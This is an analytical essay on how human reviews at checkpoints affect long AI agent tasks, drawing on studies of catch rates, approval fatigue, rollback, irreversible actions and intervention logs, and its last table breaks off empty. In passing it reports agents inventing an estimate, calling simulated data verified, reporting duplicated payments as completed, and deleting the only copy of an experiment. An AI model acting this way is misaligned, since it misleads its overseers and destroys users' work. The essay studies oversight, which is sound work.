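In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. But in 23 cases they checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they tested for a problem that was not there, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example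 did not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The catch rate is therefore probably linked to the length of a review, and a schedule that assumes short reviews should also assume a lower d.

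Reviewers' confidence did not reliably indicate whether the defect was gone. In 34 of the 43 cases where it remained, reviewers rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. A project that asked for a second opinion only when the reviewer felt unsure would miss most of these cases.

A similar catch rate appears for a different kind of work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The agent answered questions by browsing the web, and people judged whether its answers were right. The project consisted of three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

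In the first study, participants worked alongside the agent on tasks such as comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. The agent could not find the youth price in six attempts and made up an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed. In the second study, the researchers tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries were tested on different tasks, so their results are only roughly comparable.

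The final study was better controlled. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with the standard display and four with a new one that linked each requirement to the relevant part of the agent's record. The published accuracy figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. They rejected two of 24 correct answers with the standard display and none with the new one. The new display mainly made participants more confident. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one.

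At these rates, frequent reviews would roughly double an agent's half-life, and the eight-hour task would succeed between 4% and 8% of the time, depending on the display and the schedule. The conditions were favourable in one respect, because participants had a web browser and about five minutes per answer. Many of them redid the task themselves, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent on an eight-hour task.

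People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a process can look reasonable and still be wrong, as in the step-by-step studies, where agents took sensible steps based on a false belief. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run because reviewing outputs alone misses errors, but seeing more of the process does not help if the reviewer checks only that it seems logical. In the study of summaries, the catch rate was lowest with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently.

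### Approval habits

Outside experiments, people rarely come to every review fresh. Research on automation has long described complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable, and automation bias, in which they defer to its output instead of looking for evidence of their own. Some of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment likewise said they examined the agent's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

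Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

People could review well and still approve 97% of requests, because most requests are probably for routine, safe commands that even a perfect reviewer would approve. The approval rate does limit how high d can be, since people cannot catch more bad requests than they reject. With 3% of requests rejected, users would catch at most 30% of the bad ones if one request in ten were bad, but they could be catching all of them if one in a hundred were bad.

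Anthropic also tested people's judgment directly, and reports that its automatic check matched or beat manual review on every measure. According to the software vendor Hyrax, people in this test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's performance did not decline.

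These numbers are second-hand, Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and catching a dangerous command is different from catching a mistake in the work. But if people caught mistakes at the same rates, their approvals would lengthen an agent's half-life by about 20% early in a session and 5% later, which is hardly worth the interruption.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little scrutiny. A plan is closer than an individual request to what a reviewer would see at a checkpoint. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something done differently, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how many flawed plans they catch.

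### Longer segments or more frequent reviews

None of these studies measured d for segments of a long task or varied segment length while keeping everything else the same. Several findings give reason to expect d to fall as segments grow. Participants in the web-browsing studies found long records of the agent's actions overwhelming, and missed errors because they had not opened every screenshot. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 software developers, participants had mostly given agents small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises those interviews as describing spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews, and cites a study of four engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

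Automated judges also seem to do worse on long runs, at least when they have to find the exact step of a mistake. GPT-5.5 located 63% of first mistakes in the biology runs, which averaged about ten steps, but only 22% in the software runs, which averaged about 30. Biology and software differ in other ways too, but Rahman and colleagues say accuracy also falls with length within each field. The chart that should support this is missing from their preprint.

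However, longer runs may be easier to recognise as flawed, because a reviewer needs to notice only one error. In the data used to train Scout, flawed computer-use runs contained an average of 7.5 wrong steps, and flawed software runs contained 2.8. This may partly explain why every judge caught a larger share of flawed runs in computer use than in software, even though runs in the two fields are similar in length. If one error tends to lead to others, a segment that goes wrong early will often be visibly flawed by the end, so the main danger is a segment with a single error that is hard to notice.

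With human reviewers, the number of reviews may matter more than the length of each one. If d stayed the same however often reviews took place, it would be best to review almost continuously. But frequent reviews mean that most segments are sound, and a long series of sound segments makes reviewers stop looking. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a hint that this can happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

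A small drop in attention can cancel the benefit of extra reviews. With hourly reviews and d = 90%, the eight-hour task succeeds 47% of the time. Almost continuous reviews would raise this to 57% if d stayed at 90%, but the agent would do worse than with hourly reviews if the interruptions pushed d below 86%. The automatic check in Anthropic's test doesn't get tired, so it may be better to have software do the frequent reviews and people do the occasional ones.

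### A weak reviewer behind a good test

When automated tests run first, reviewers see only the errors the tests missed. The silent defects studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were of this kind, so the catch rate of about 45% is a reasonable first guess, though it comes from single functions that took minutes to review.

Suppose tests catch 90% of flawed segments in the eight-hour example, and a person catches 45% of the rest. The combined catch rate is 94.5%. With hourly reviews and no false alarms, the chance of success rises from 47% with the tests alone to 65% with both. Without the tests, the same person would raise it only from 0.4% to 3%.

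## Can the work be put back to a sound state?

The arithmetic so far assumes that when a reviewer rejects a segment, the agent returns to the last accepted state without extra time or effort. But a reset may require someone to restore the files the agent changed, clear its context (the record of messages, actions and results that the model reads before each step), and correct the plan or instruction that caused the error. If the files are restored but the context still contains a false belief that led to the change, the agent will probably make the same change again. If the instruction was wrong, restoring the files and clearing the context won't help unless someone also corrects the instruction.

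### Restoring files and context

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested parts of the reset separately. Their system saves the agent's context and workspace files before each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, write a note about what went wrong, and resume from there with the note in its context. The test consisted of 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, a program told the agent the first requirement it had not met, and a run ended once the agent had failed the same requirement five times in a row. GPT-5.4 achieved these results:

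| What the agent does when stuck | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, and keeps notes | 87.8% |
| Restores context and keeps notes, but leaves the files as they are | 43.9% |
| Restores files and keeps notes, but leaves the context as it is | 65.9% |
| Restores files and context, but keeps no notes | 51.2% |
| Carries on without a reset | 62.2% |

A partial reset can be worse than no reset. Agents that restored their context but not their files did much worse than agents that carried on, probably because the restored context no longer matched the files. Agents without notes also did worse, and Zhuang and colleagues suggest that they repeated decisions that had already failed. The difference between 65.9% and 62.2% is only three assignments, which could easily be noise.

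How far back the agent goes also matters. One assignment was to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue some files without changing six that were deliberately malformed. An agent that carried on after its mistakes repaired the library but overwrote the six files and couldn't recreate their exact contents. Another started from scratch after each failure, which restored the files but discarded the repairs. None of its 26 restarts succeeded. The agent with the full system returned to the point just before the catalogue step, noted which setting had done the damage, and met all ten requirements.

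Even a full reset often fails. From the same 50 failed states, agents that could rewind recovered 30% of the time, compared with 8% for agents that carried on. A segment that has already failed several times is probably hard, so retrying it will succeed less often than the earlier arithmetic suggests.

### Errors that a restore would repeat

Wang and colleagues also considered what would have fixed each of their 95 failed runs. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failures by teams of agents, and seven from a more varied collection. In each run, the annotating model looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure.

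It judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In ten of those, for example, the agent managing a team passed on a garbled or substituted task description. The agents doing the work never received the real question, and restoring their files would not have supplied it. In the remaining four runs, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore would not reach.

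Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks, so these are a model's judgments about what would have happened. A restored agent might choose a better plan by chance. But Zhuang and colleagues' agents did poorly without notes, which also suggests that retrying is much more useful when the agent has learned something from the last attempt.

Suppose the agent doing the eight-hour task has a one-hour half-life and a perfect reviewer checks its work every hour. Half the one-hour segments fail at the first attempt. If 59% of those (56 out of 95) keep failing until someone supplies new information, the agent gets stuck on 29% of segments, or an average of 2.4 of the eight. Without that information, it completes the whole task 6% of the time (0.705^8), compared with 0.4% for an unchecked run and near-certain success with unlimited, independent retries. This is only an illustration, because the 59%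 comes from very different tasks.

### What a reviewer needs to look at

In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. If a run with these values were divided into ten equal segments, the fault would enter in the second and become visible in the ninth. A reviewer who looked only at the latest work might find each of the six segments in between reasonable. Sending back the ninth segment would then return the agent to a state that already contained the error, so the reviewer needs several older saved states as well as the most recent one.

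Most of these runs were short, however. The median length was 33 steps for one group of Who&When runs and nine for the other. The median gap was only 5.5 steps, though the largest was 126. Some of the runs would fit within a single segment of a long task, so a reviewer would see the fault and its symptom together.

People can also mark a step that comes after the original error. Human annotators had marked the decisive mistake in each Who&When run. The model chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When the model chose an earlier step, the plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, which the agent then acted on at the step the annotators had marked.

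In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error was introduced. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 19 others they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A reviewer should therefore check the plan and its supporting facts against the original request and the evidence so far, as well as inspecting the newest files.

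A reviewer who rejects work should explain which assumption was wrong or provide the missing fact. Just telling an agent that it has made a mistake can do damage if the reviewer is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents falsely accused of errors sometimes undid correct work. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction by about 72%. Unless the reviewer keeps a copy of the original, a false alarm can do more harm than the time lost redoing a sound segment.

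### Actions that stay done

Restoring files does not undo what has happened outside the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues' system cannot reverse network requests or changes to external services. But it avoids repeating actions from before the restore point by recovering their results from a log.

Other systems are less carefully designed. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis in which Guanlong Wu and others found five ways checkpoint-and-rollback systems can fail, and demonstrated a double payment and unauthorised mail forwarding. After a restore, an agent may have no record that it has already paid, or it may write a slightly different request that the payment service treats as new. None of the 95 runs in Wang and colleagues' sample changed an outside system, so their finding that a restore would have sufficed in 35 runs does not apply to such cases.

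Duplicate actions can also occur without a restore. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models over 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, where some requests timed out or arrived twice. Leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when an immediate check of the service could show whether it had gone through. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when a timed-out request was still on its way. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of runs had a duplicate.

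An agent cannot fully solve the problem of delayed requests by checking. After a timeout, it cannot tell a payment that will never go through from one that will go through in an hour. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend the failed payment, and it will also resend the delayed one if the delay is long enough. It could wait safely only if it knew the longest possible delay.

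A better solution is to change the service so that it accepts a unique label with each request, called an idempotency key, and acts on each key at most once. When every action that created or changed something accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so a reviewer who relied on their reports would have missed most of the duplicates. *UndoBench* (2026) also found that agents recovered poorly from faults, completing 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions but only 39.0% when faults were injected.

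Agents can also do permanent damage inside their own workspace. Rahman and colleagues audited the runs in their study, including those that had solved the task, and found 65 unsafe actions. All were unnecessary, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

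The 65 unsafe actions occurred in fewer than 3% of about 2,500 runs. That count depends on language models' judgments, which differed more on this question than on others. A saved copy of the disk would have made some of the damage reversible. But a reviewer who checked only whether the task was complete would have seen nothing wrong, and the data would already have been gone.

### Checking before the act

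When work is reversible, catching an error at the end of a segment limits the loss to having to redo that segment. Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards prevents none of the damage, however short the segment or skilled the reviewer.

Suppose an action is wrong with probability b and a wrong one does damage M. Without a check beforehand, the expected damage is bM. A reviewer with catch rate d and false-alarm rate f who sees the action first reduces it to b(1 − d)M. If the review costs c, and wrongly blocking a sound action costs B, the check is worthwhile when

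b × d × M > c + (1 − b) × f × B.

For example, suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being wrong and would do $2,000 of damage if it were. A reviewer who catches 45% of wrong payments saves $9 per payment on average. If each review costs $2, f is 10% and a false alarm costs $5, checking costs about $2.50 per payment, so it is worth doing. If a wrong payment did only $200 of damage, checking would save 90 cents per payment, which is less than it costs.

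Unlike the best interval between ordinary checkpoints, this condition does not depend on the agent's half-life or how long it has been working. The check belongs immediately before the action.

Retries make the timing of outgoing actions more important. With hourly reviews and a one-hour half-life, each segment takes two attempts on average, so the eight-hour task takes 16. If the agent emails a customer once in each attempt, the customer receives an average of 16 emails, half of them based on rejected work. If the agent drafts each email but sends it only after the reviewer accepts the segment, the customer receives eight. Cordon, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues review, similarly holds outgoing actions in an outbox until they pass validation.

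*Revisable by Design* (2026) also recommends postponing irreversible steps. It distinguishes actions that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that cannot even be compensated for. Refunding a duplicate charge, for instance, compensates the customer but does not erase the charge. According to the paper, a better model cannot make an irreversible action reversible, although better tools sometimes can. Some actions, such as asking a question whose answer the agent needs to continue, cannot wait until the end of a segment, so the reviewer has to check them immediately.

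Agents should not ask for approval before every action, because people soon stop paying attention to such requests. Only irreversible actions with serious consequences justify interrupting someone, but they can be hard to identify automatically. A simple text-pattern search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' audit. *POLAR* (2026) proposes working out how each action could be undone and showing the recovery steps to the person before they approve it. If there are none, the person knows the action needs closer attention.

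### Resuming from an audited record

An agent can also continue from a record of what has been verified, instead of returning to a saved copy. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles, each played by a language model. A manager keeps a list of requirements, files and facts, and sets one subtask at a time with criteria for accepting it. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor, which can inspect the computer but not change the work, checks the result without seeing the executor's full transcript. The manager marks an item as complete only if the audit supports it, and can ask the user for information or permission.

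This clears the context and allows the plan to change after every subtask, but it does not automatically restore files. If the executor damages something, a later executor has to repair it. But the record can sometimes prevent the damage. In one task, the agent had to document the errors in a spreadsheet before fixing them. An agent working in a single session fixed the spreadsheet too early and destroyed evidence it still needed. When the roles were divided, the manager listed the missing evidence as unfinished, and the next executor collected it before making the repair.

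In the best-matched comparisons, Ma and colleagues used the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, and the same coding agent, Claude Code, with and without their system. With the system, the pass rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine graphical applications with the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The system used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from the audits, the fresh contexts or the extra computation.

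The pass rate on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks, rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, but this comparison is less informative because the new system could use the command line and the baseline could not. Six of the tasks required information or permission from a user, simulated by another language model. The average score on these six rose from 0.23 to 0.56 out of 1, though the system fully completed none of them. Ma and colleagues found that when the user's new information did not replace older evidence in the record, the auditor could confirm an outdated result.

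## Does checking partway help in practice?

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents real work every day, and the company's logs show how often a person steps in before the work is done. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* presents results for January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

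Over a six-month period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI concluded that agents still need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used the same chart to show that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. He put the 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the whole period.

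OpenAI's later figures show that agents finish many more long tasks alone than a constant hazard predicts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That horizon implies a half-life of about 47 minutes, so an agent would complete fewer than 1% of tasks in the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range. If that were right, nearly every success at this length would need help, and intervention would be very useful.

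### Why counting interventions does not show their effect

The researchers chose when to step in, so OpenAI's figures are observational and don't establish that the interventions helped. If the researchers had interrupted 60% of tasks at random without affecting the outcomes, about 60% of the successful tasks would still have included an intervention, which also fits "more than half".

The same figure is compatible with interventions that help enormously. Suppose people leave an agent alone when a run is going well and step in when it gets into trouble:

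| | Tasks | Would succeed without help | Succeed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going well, nobody steps in | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| In trouble, a person steps in | 60 | 6 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 78 |

In this example, 54% of successes involve an intervention, and interventions nearly double the number of successes. But tasks with an intervention succeed 70% of the time, compared with 90% for tasks without one, so a simple comparison would make interventions look harmful. Medical researchers have the same problem when the sickest patients get the most treatment. The comparison could also make interventions look more helpful than they are, if researchers abandon hopeless runs and help only the promising ones.

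Interventions also include more than reviews. A researcher may step in to correct a mistake, answer a question or change the request. OpenAI's figure does not separate these cases, and "at least one" intervention could mean a single remark or a dozen corrections.

Scheduled reviews of every segment would be hard to fit into these researchers' days. By October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, and two thirds of them ran four or more agents at once at peak times, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Someone who spent eight hours a day only watching those agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent running time, and the work done in that hour might take a person several hours. Researchers probably step in when they happen to notice a problem, rather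 than at regular checkpoints, as in the model.

### How often agents finish long tasks alone

In November, OpenAI published an update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with a longer series and a revised method. It gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. The last row below shows the expected success rates for the longer tasks if doubling the length squared the success rate, as a constant hazard implies.

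| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4 to 8 hours, predicted from the first row | 5% | 21% |

Success falls more slowly with task length than the constant-hazard model predicts. A Weibull curve through the two October figures would have a κ of about 0.44, lower than Hamilton found for leading models on METR's tasks.

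Differences between tasks probably explain much of this. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models). Monitoring a training run can take a person hours while offering few chances for error. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they may hand over a long task only when it suits an agent. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the improvement since March.

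Success also improved on long tasks without a matching improvement on short ones. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October, but Naam's November estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon was 16 minutes, barely above his September estimate. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent that improves that much on long tasks should also have a much longer 80% horizon. This comparison is rough because the method changed between the two posts.

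The October figures give some idea of what a reviewer could learn at the halfway point. If each longer task is like two of the shorter ones in a row, an agent would get the first half right 46% of the time and both halves right 35% of the time. Of every 100 runs, 65 would fail, and 54 of those would already have gone wrong by the midpoint. An agent that got the first half right would complete the whole task correctly 76% of the time.

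A good reviewer at the midpoint could therefore stop most failing runs before the agent does the second half of the work. It is less clear how many of those runs a retry would save. If tasks differ as much as these figures suggest, many of the runs that fail in the first half are on tasks the agent would fail again.

The published success rates may also be too high. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If the classifier counted some of this flawed work as successful, unattended agents do worse than the table suggests, and reviewers have more mistakes to catch.

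Figures from other companies are hard to compare with OpenAI's. In Anthropic's chart of its own research work, as Naam describes it, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none autonomously. The difference is more likely to come from how the two companies define "autonomous" than from Anthropic's models being much less able to work alone. For instance, the companies may treat a person's initial directions or final review differently.

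### Checks at every handoff or only at the end

Experimenters can avoid self-selected interventions by deciding in advance where the checks go. Singh and Pawar (2026) did this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with a chain of four language-model agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it for consistency. Each agent after the first received only the previous agent's text.

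Their example of how an error spreads begins with a false figure for Boeing's costs, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% increase from it. The third attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the fourth, which has no source documents, approves the report, calling it well reasoned.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output across 140 questions and compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks. Another ran a program that compared figures with the correct ones after the last agent finished. The third ran the same program after every handoff and passed corrections to the next agent.

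| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The researchers concluded that the timing of checks matters more than whether there are any. They describe placement as the only difference between the two versions with checks, but the versions also differed in whether corrections followed. The check at the end could flag errors but could not fix them or send the report back. It could not have lowered the number of surviving errors, so its small advantage over no checks is presumably due to chance. The experiment shows that checks followed by corrections work better than a check that nobody acts on. In the checkpoint model, by contrast, a rejection at the end sends the agent back to the start.

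Another of their experiments isolates the effect of delay better, because it applied the same detectors to every agent's output in the chain. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, flagged 72% of the planted errors in the first agent's output, 60% in the second's, 53% in the third's and 51% in the fourth's. The rate for a program with access to the correct figures fell from 92% to 67%. A reviewer who waits may therefore catch fewer errors, because later work hides the original mistake. However, some errors may have gone undetected at later stages because they were no longer there. In the version without checks, the later agents' rewriting had removed 39% of the planted figures by the final report.

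Repeating a check helped very little. The check at the first handoff caught 261 of the 346 errors, and the next two caught only five of the 85 it missed. If each later check had an independent chance of catching an old error, the two would have caught about 48 of those 85, which is evidence against assuming independence. All three checks ran the same program, so if it failed to match a figure once, it probably tended to miss it again.

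Singh and Pawar recommend prioritising the check after the first agent. Their design favours that check because they planted every error just before it. When agents make their own mistakes, some will occur at later stages, and only a later check can catch those early.

The checks also left gaps in some reports. In 87 of the 266 cases they caught, the false figure was removed but the next agent failed to use the correction. These gaps appear to be why the quality score, which measures internal consistency, was lower with checks at every handoff than with no checks. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct figure, so false alarms were not the cause. A report with a missing number is still better for a reader than a coherent report built on a false one.

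### When agents check their own work

Agents tend to leave checking their work until late in a task. People would gain less from adding checkpoints if agents already checked throughout. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, examined 193 runs on 45 command-line tasks, using three models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified each of 4,842 steps by what the agent was doing, such as planning, acting or verifying.

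Verification made up at most 14% of the agents' output. The agents did almost none early in a run and the most just before the end, so they mostly used it as a final inspection. Failed runs on long tasks often go wrong early, so an agent that waits this long to check has usually spent much of the run building on the mistake.

Runs with more verification passed more often. When Shen and colleagues divided the runs into thirds by the share of output devoted to verification, the pass rate was 36% in the lowest third and 74% in the highest. No run without verification passed.

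This association does not show that extra checking would double the success rate. An agent that gets stuck may never produce anything to check, in which case failure causes the lack of checking. The researchers also pooled different models and setups, and a stronger model might both check more and succeed more. Even in the third of runs with the most checking, about a quarter failed.

The timing of agents' own checks suggests that a person's review would add most in the first half of a task, when it would cover work the agent has probably not checked. A review near the end would partly duplicate the check the agent is about to do anyway.

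Splitting up the work can also cause problems. Shen and colleagues tried six ways of dividing the same tasks among several agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. These teams went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, almost always by repeating something another agent had already tried. Agents that had just taken over part of a task made tool errors up to 2.3 times as often in their first two steps as they did later, apparently because they lacked background.

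A checkpoint that starts a fresh session could have the same drawback, but a long record causes problems too. Over a single agent's run, the share of earlier steps it needed for its current work fell from 33% to 14%, so the useful information became harder to find.

Shen and colleagues built a system that tries to avoid both problems. Every agent keeps the original instruction and the conditions for accepting its part of the work, and receives only the results that its part depends on. The system checks each subtask and the whole task, and sends failed work back for repair. It did better than the alternatives they tested on two sets of programming tasks. But it also changed how the work was divided and how information flowed between agents, so it's unclear how much the checks contributed.

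### An experiment that would test the model

The model predicts how the benefit of checkpoints changes with task length, so a full test has to vary both length and checking frequency. Zhao and colleagues varied the interval between checks when testing GPT-6 Astra, but every chain had 16 steps. Singh and Pawar varied the placement of checks in a pipeline with a fixed number of agents. OpenAI's records cover tasks of many lengths, but its researchers chose when to intervene.

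A suitable experiment would use projects that can stop at several points, with hidden tests at each one. The same project could then serve as a one-hour, two-hour or four-hour task, so a difference in success between lengths would not simply reflect harder kinds of work. Skilled people would do the projects first to establish how long each task takes a human. The experimenters would then randomly assign runs to different checking intervals, including no checks. Reviewers would accept or reject the work without seeing the hidden tests, which would later be used to determine whether each decision was right. The experimenters could then measure the catch rate and false-alarm rate for every segment length, instead of assuming that they stay the same.

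For an agent with a one-hour half-life, and reviewers who check every hour, catch 90% of flawed segments and raise no false alarms, the model predicts these success rates:

| Human time for the task | No checks | Hourly checks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 2 hours | 25% | 83% | 3.3 |
| 4 hours | 6% | 68% | 11 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 47% | 120 |

The last column is the most informative. In the model, each extra hour multiplies the advantage of the checked runs by 1.8, because every segment is another chance to catch an error. If people instead help mainly by supplying one fact the agent lacks, the ratio should be roughly the same at every task length.

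Several comparison groups would show where any benefit comes from. Some agents should stop every hour, summarise their work and continue in a fresh session without a review, which would measure the effect of the interruption. Others should get the same total time with a human, but all at the start, to test whether the timing of the help matters. The unchecked agents should also get as much computing time as the checked ones. Extra computing alone should not help much on the four-hour task, because two complete attempts would raise success only from 6% to 12%, even if the better one were always chosen.

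Four-hour tasks are probably long enough for this agent. At eight hours, the unchecked group would produce too few successes to measure. At four hours, 200 unchecked runs should produce about 12 successes if the hazard is constant and 40 if it follows a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, so the experiment could also distinguish between the two.

The reviewing would take a manageable amount of time. At the catch rate above, an hourly schedule needs about seven reviews per four-hour task, including reviews of repeated segments. If each review takes seven minutes, 200 runs would need about 170 hours of reviewing, a small fraction of the time METR's professionals spent on timing its tasks. Researchers could reduce this further by using a weaker agent on shorter tasks, because the model's predictions depend only on lengths measured in half-lives. An agent with a ten-minute half-life on a 40-minute task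 should behave like the one-hour agent on a four-hour task, though its reviewers would spend a larger share of their time getting oriented.

A company that already logs interventions could run a simpler version during ordinary work. Its software would choose some long tasks at random and, at a set point in each, ask the researcher to review the agent's work. Some researchers would ignore the request, and others would step in without being asked. The company should therefore compare all the tasks that received a request with all those that did not, regardless of what the researchers did. That would measure the effect of prompting a review, which is probably smaller than the effect of a careful review but is closer to what a manager can control.

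## Are checkpoints worth most where autonomy is said to pay most?

An agent that works alone can save a larger share of a person's time on a long job than on a short one. Someone who spends five minutes writing a request saves at most half of a ten-minute job, but up to 99% of an eight-hour one. If Ord's half-life is even roughly right, though, an unchecked agent nearly always fails long jobs. By some measures, but not all, checkpoints are therefore worth most on the jobs where autonomy could save the most time.

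### The argument for leaving agents alone

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that markets will favour AI systems that act for themselves over "tool AIs", which only give answers for people to act on. The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law from computing, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of those decisions. A firm therefore gains more from removing the overseer as the AI improves.

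Checkpoints run into the same limit. Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person, and a reviewer reads the work in a tenth of the time a person would need to do it (ρ = 0.1). An eight-hour job then takes the agent 96 minutes and the reviewer 48, so the review cuts the speed advantage from 5 times to 3.3. However fast agents become, a job reviewed in full at this reading speed can be finished at most ten times as fast as a person could do it alone. Waiting for a reviewer may take longer than the review itself. If the agent stops eight times and waits 20 minutes each time, the advantage falls to 1.6 times.

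Gwern also argued that overseers can add mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, they at first improved on the programs' choices. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games. Overseers are also hard to find in large numbers. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots for its drones, and the pressure of work risked leaving those it had approving decisions without checking them.

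This argument applies to tasks of any length, but it is stronger for long ones because the time spent on instructions stays about the same while the labour saved grows, and because some long jobs are worth doing only if nobody has to watch. AI companies seem to find the argument persuasive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes the push towards agents to business sense and user demand. Anthropic has set its coding agent to ask for permission less often by default, and OpenAI tracks the share of long tasks that its agents finish without help.

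### Four ways to measure the gain

To compare tasks of different lengths, suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour. A reviewer checks almost continuously, catches 90% of errors (d = 0.9) and raises no false alarms, and every rejection returns the work to a sound state. The agent costs nothing, a sound result is worth the labour it replaces, and a failure does no harm beyond the lost result. The checks lengthen the half-life tenfold, so the success rate falls as 2^(−0.1L/h) instead of 2^(−L/h).

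| Task length in half-lives | Success unchecked | Success checked | Ratio | Extra labour replaced per task | Extra labour per hour of reading (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
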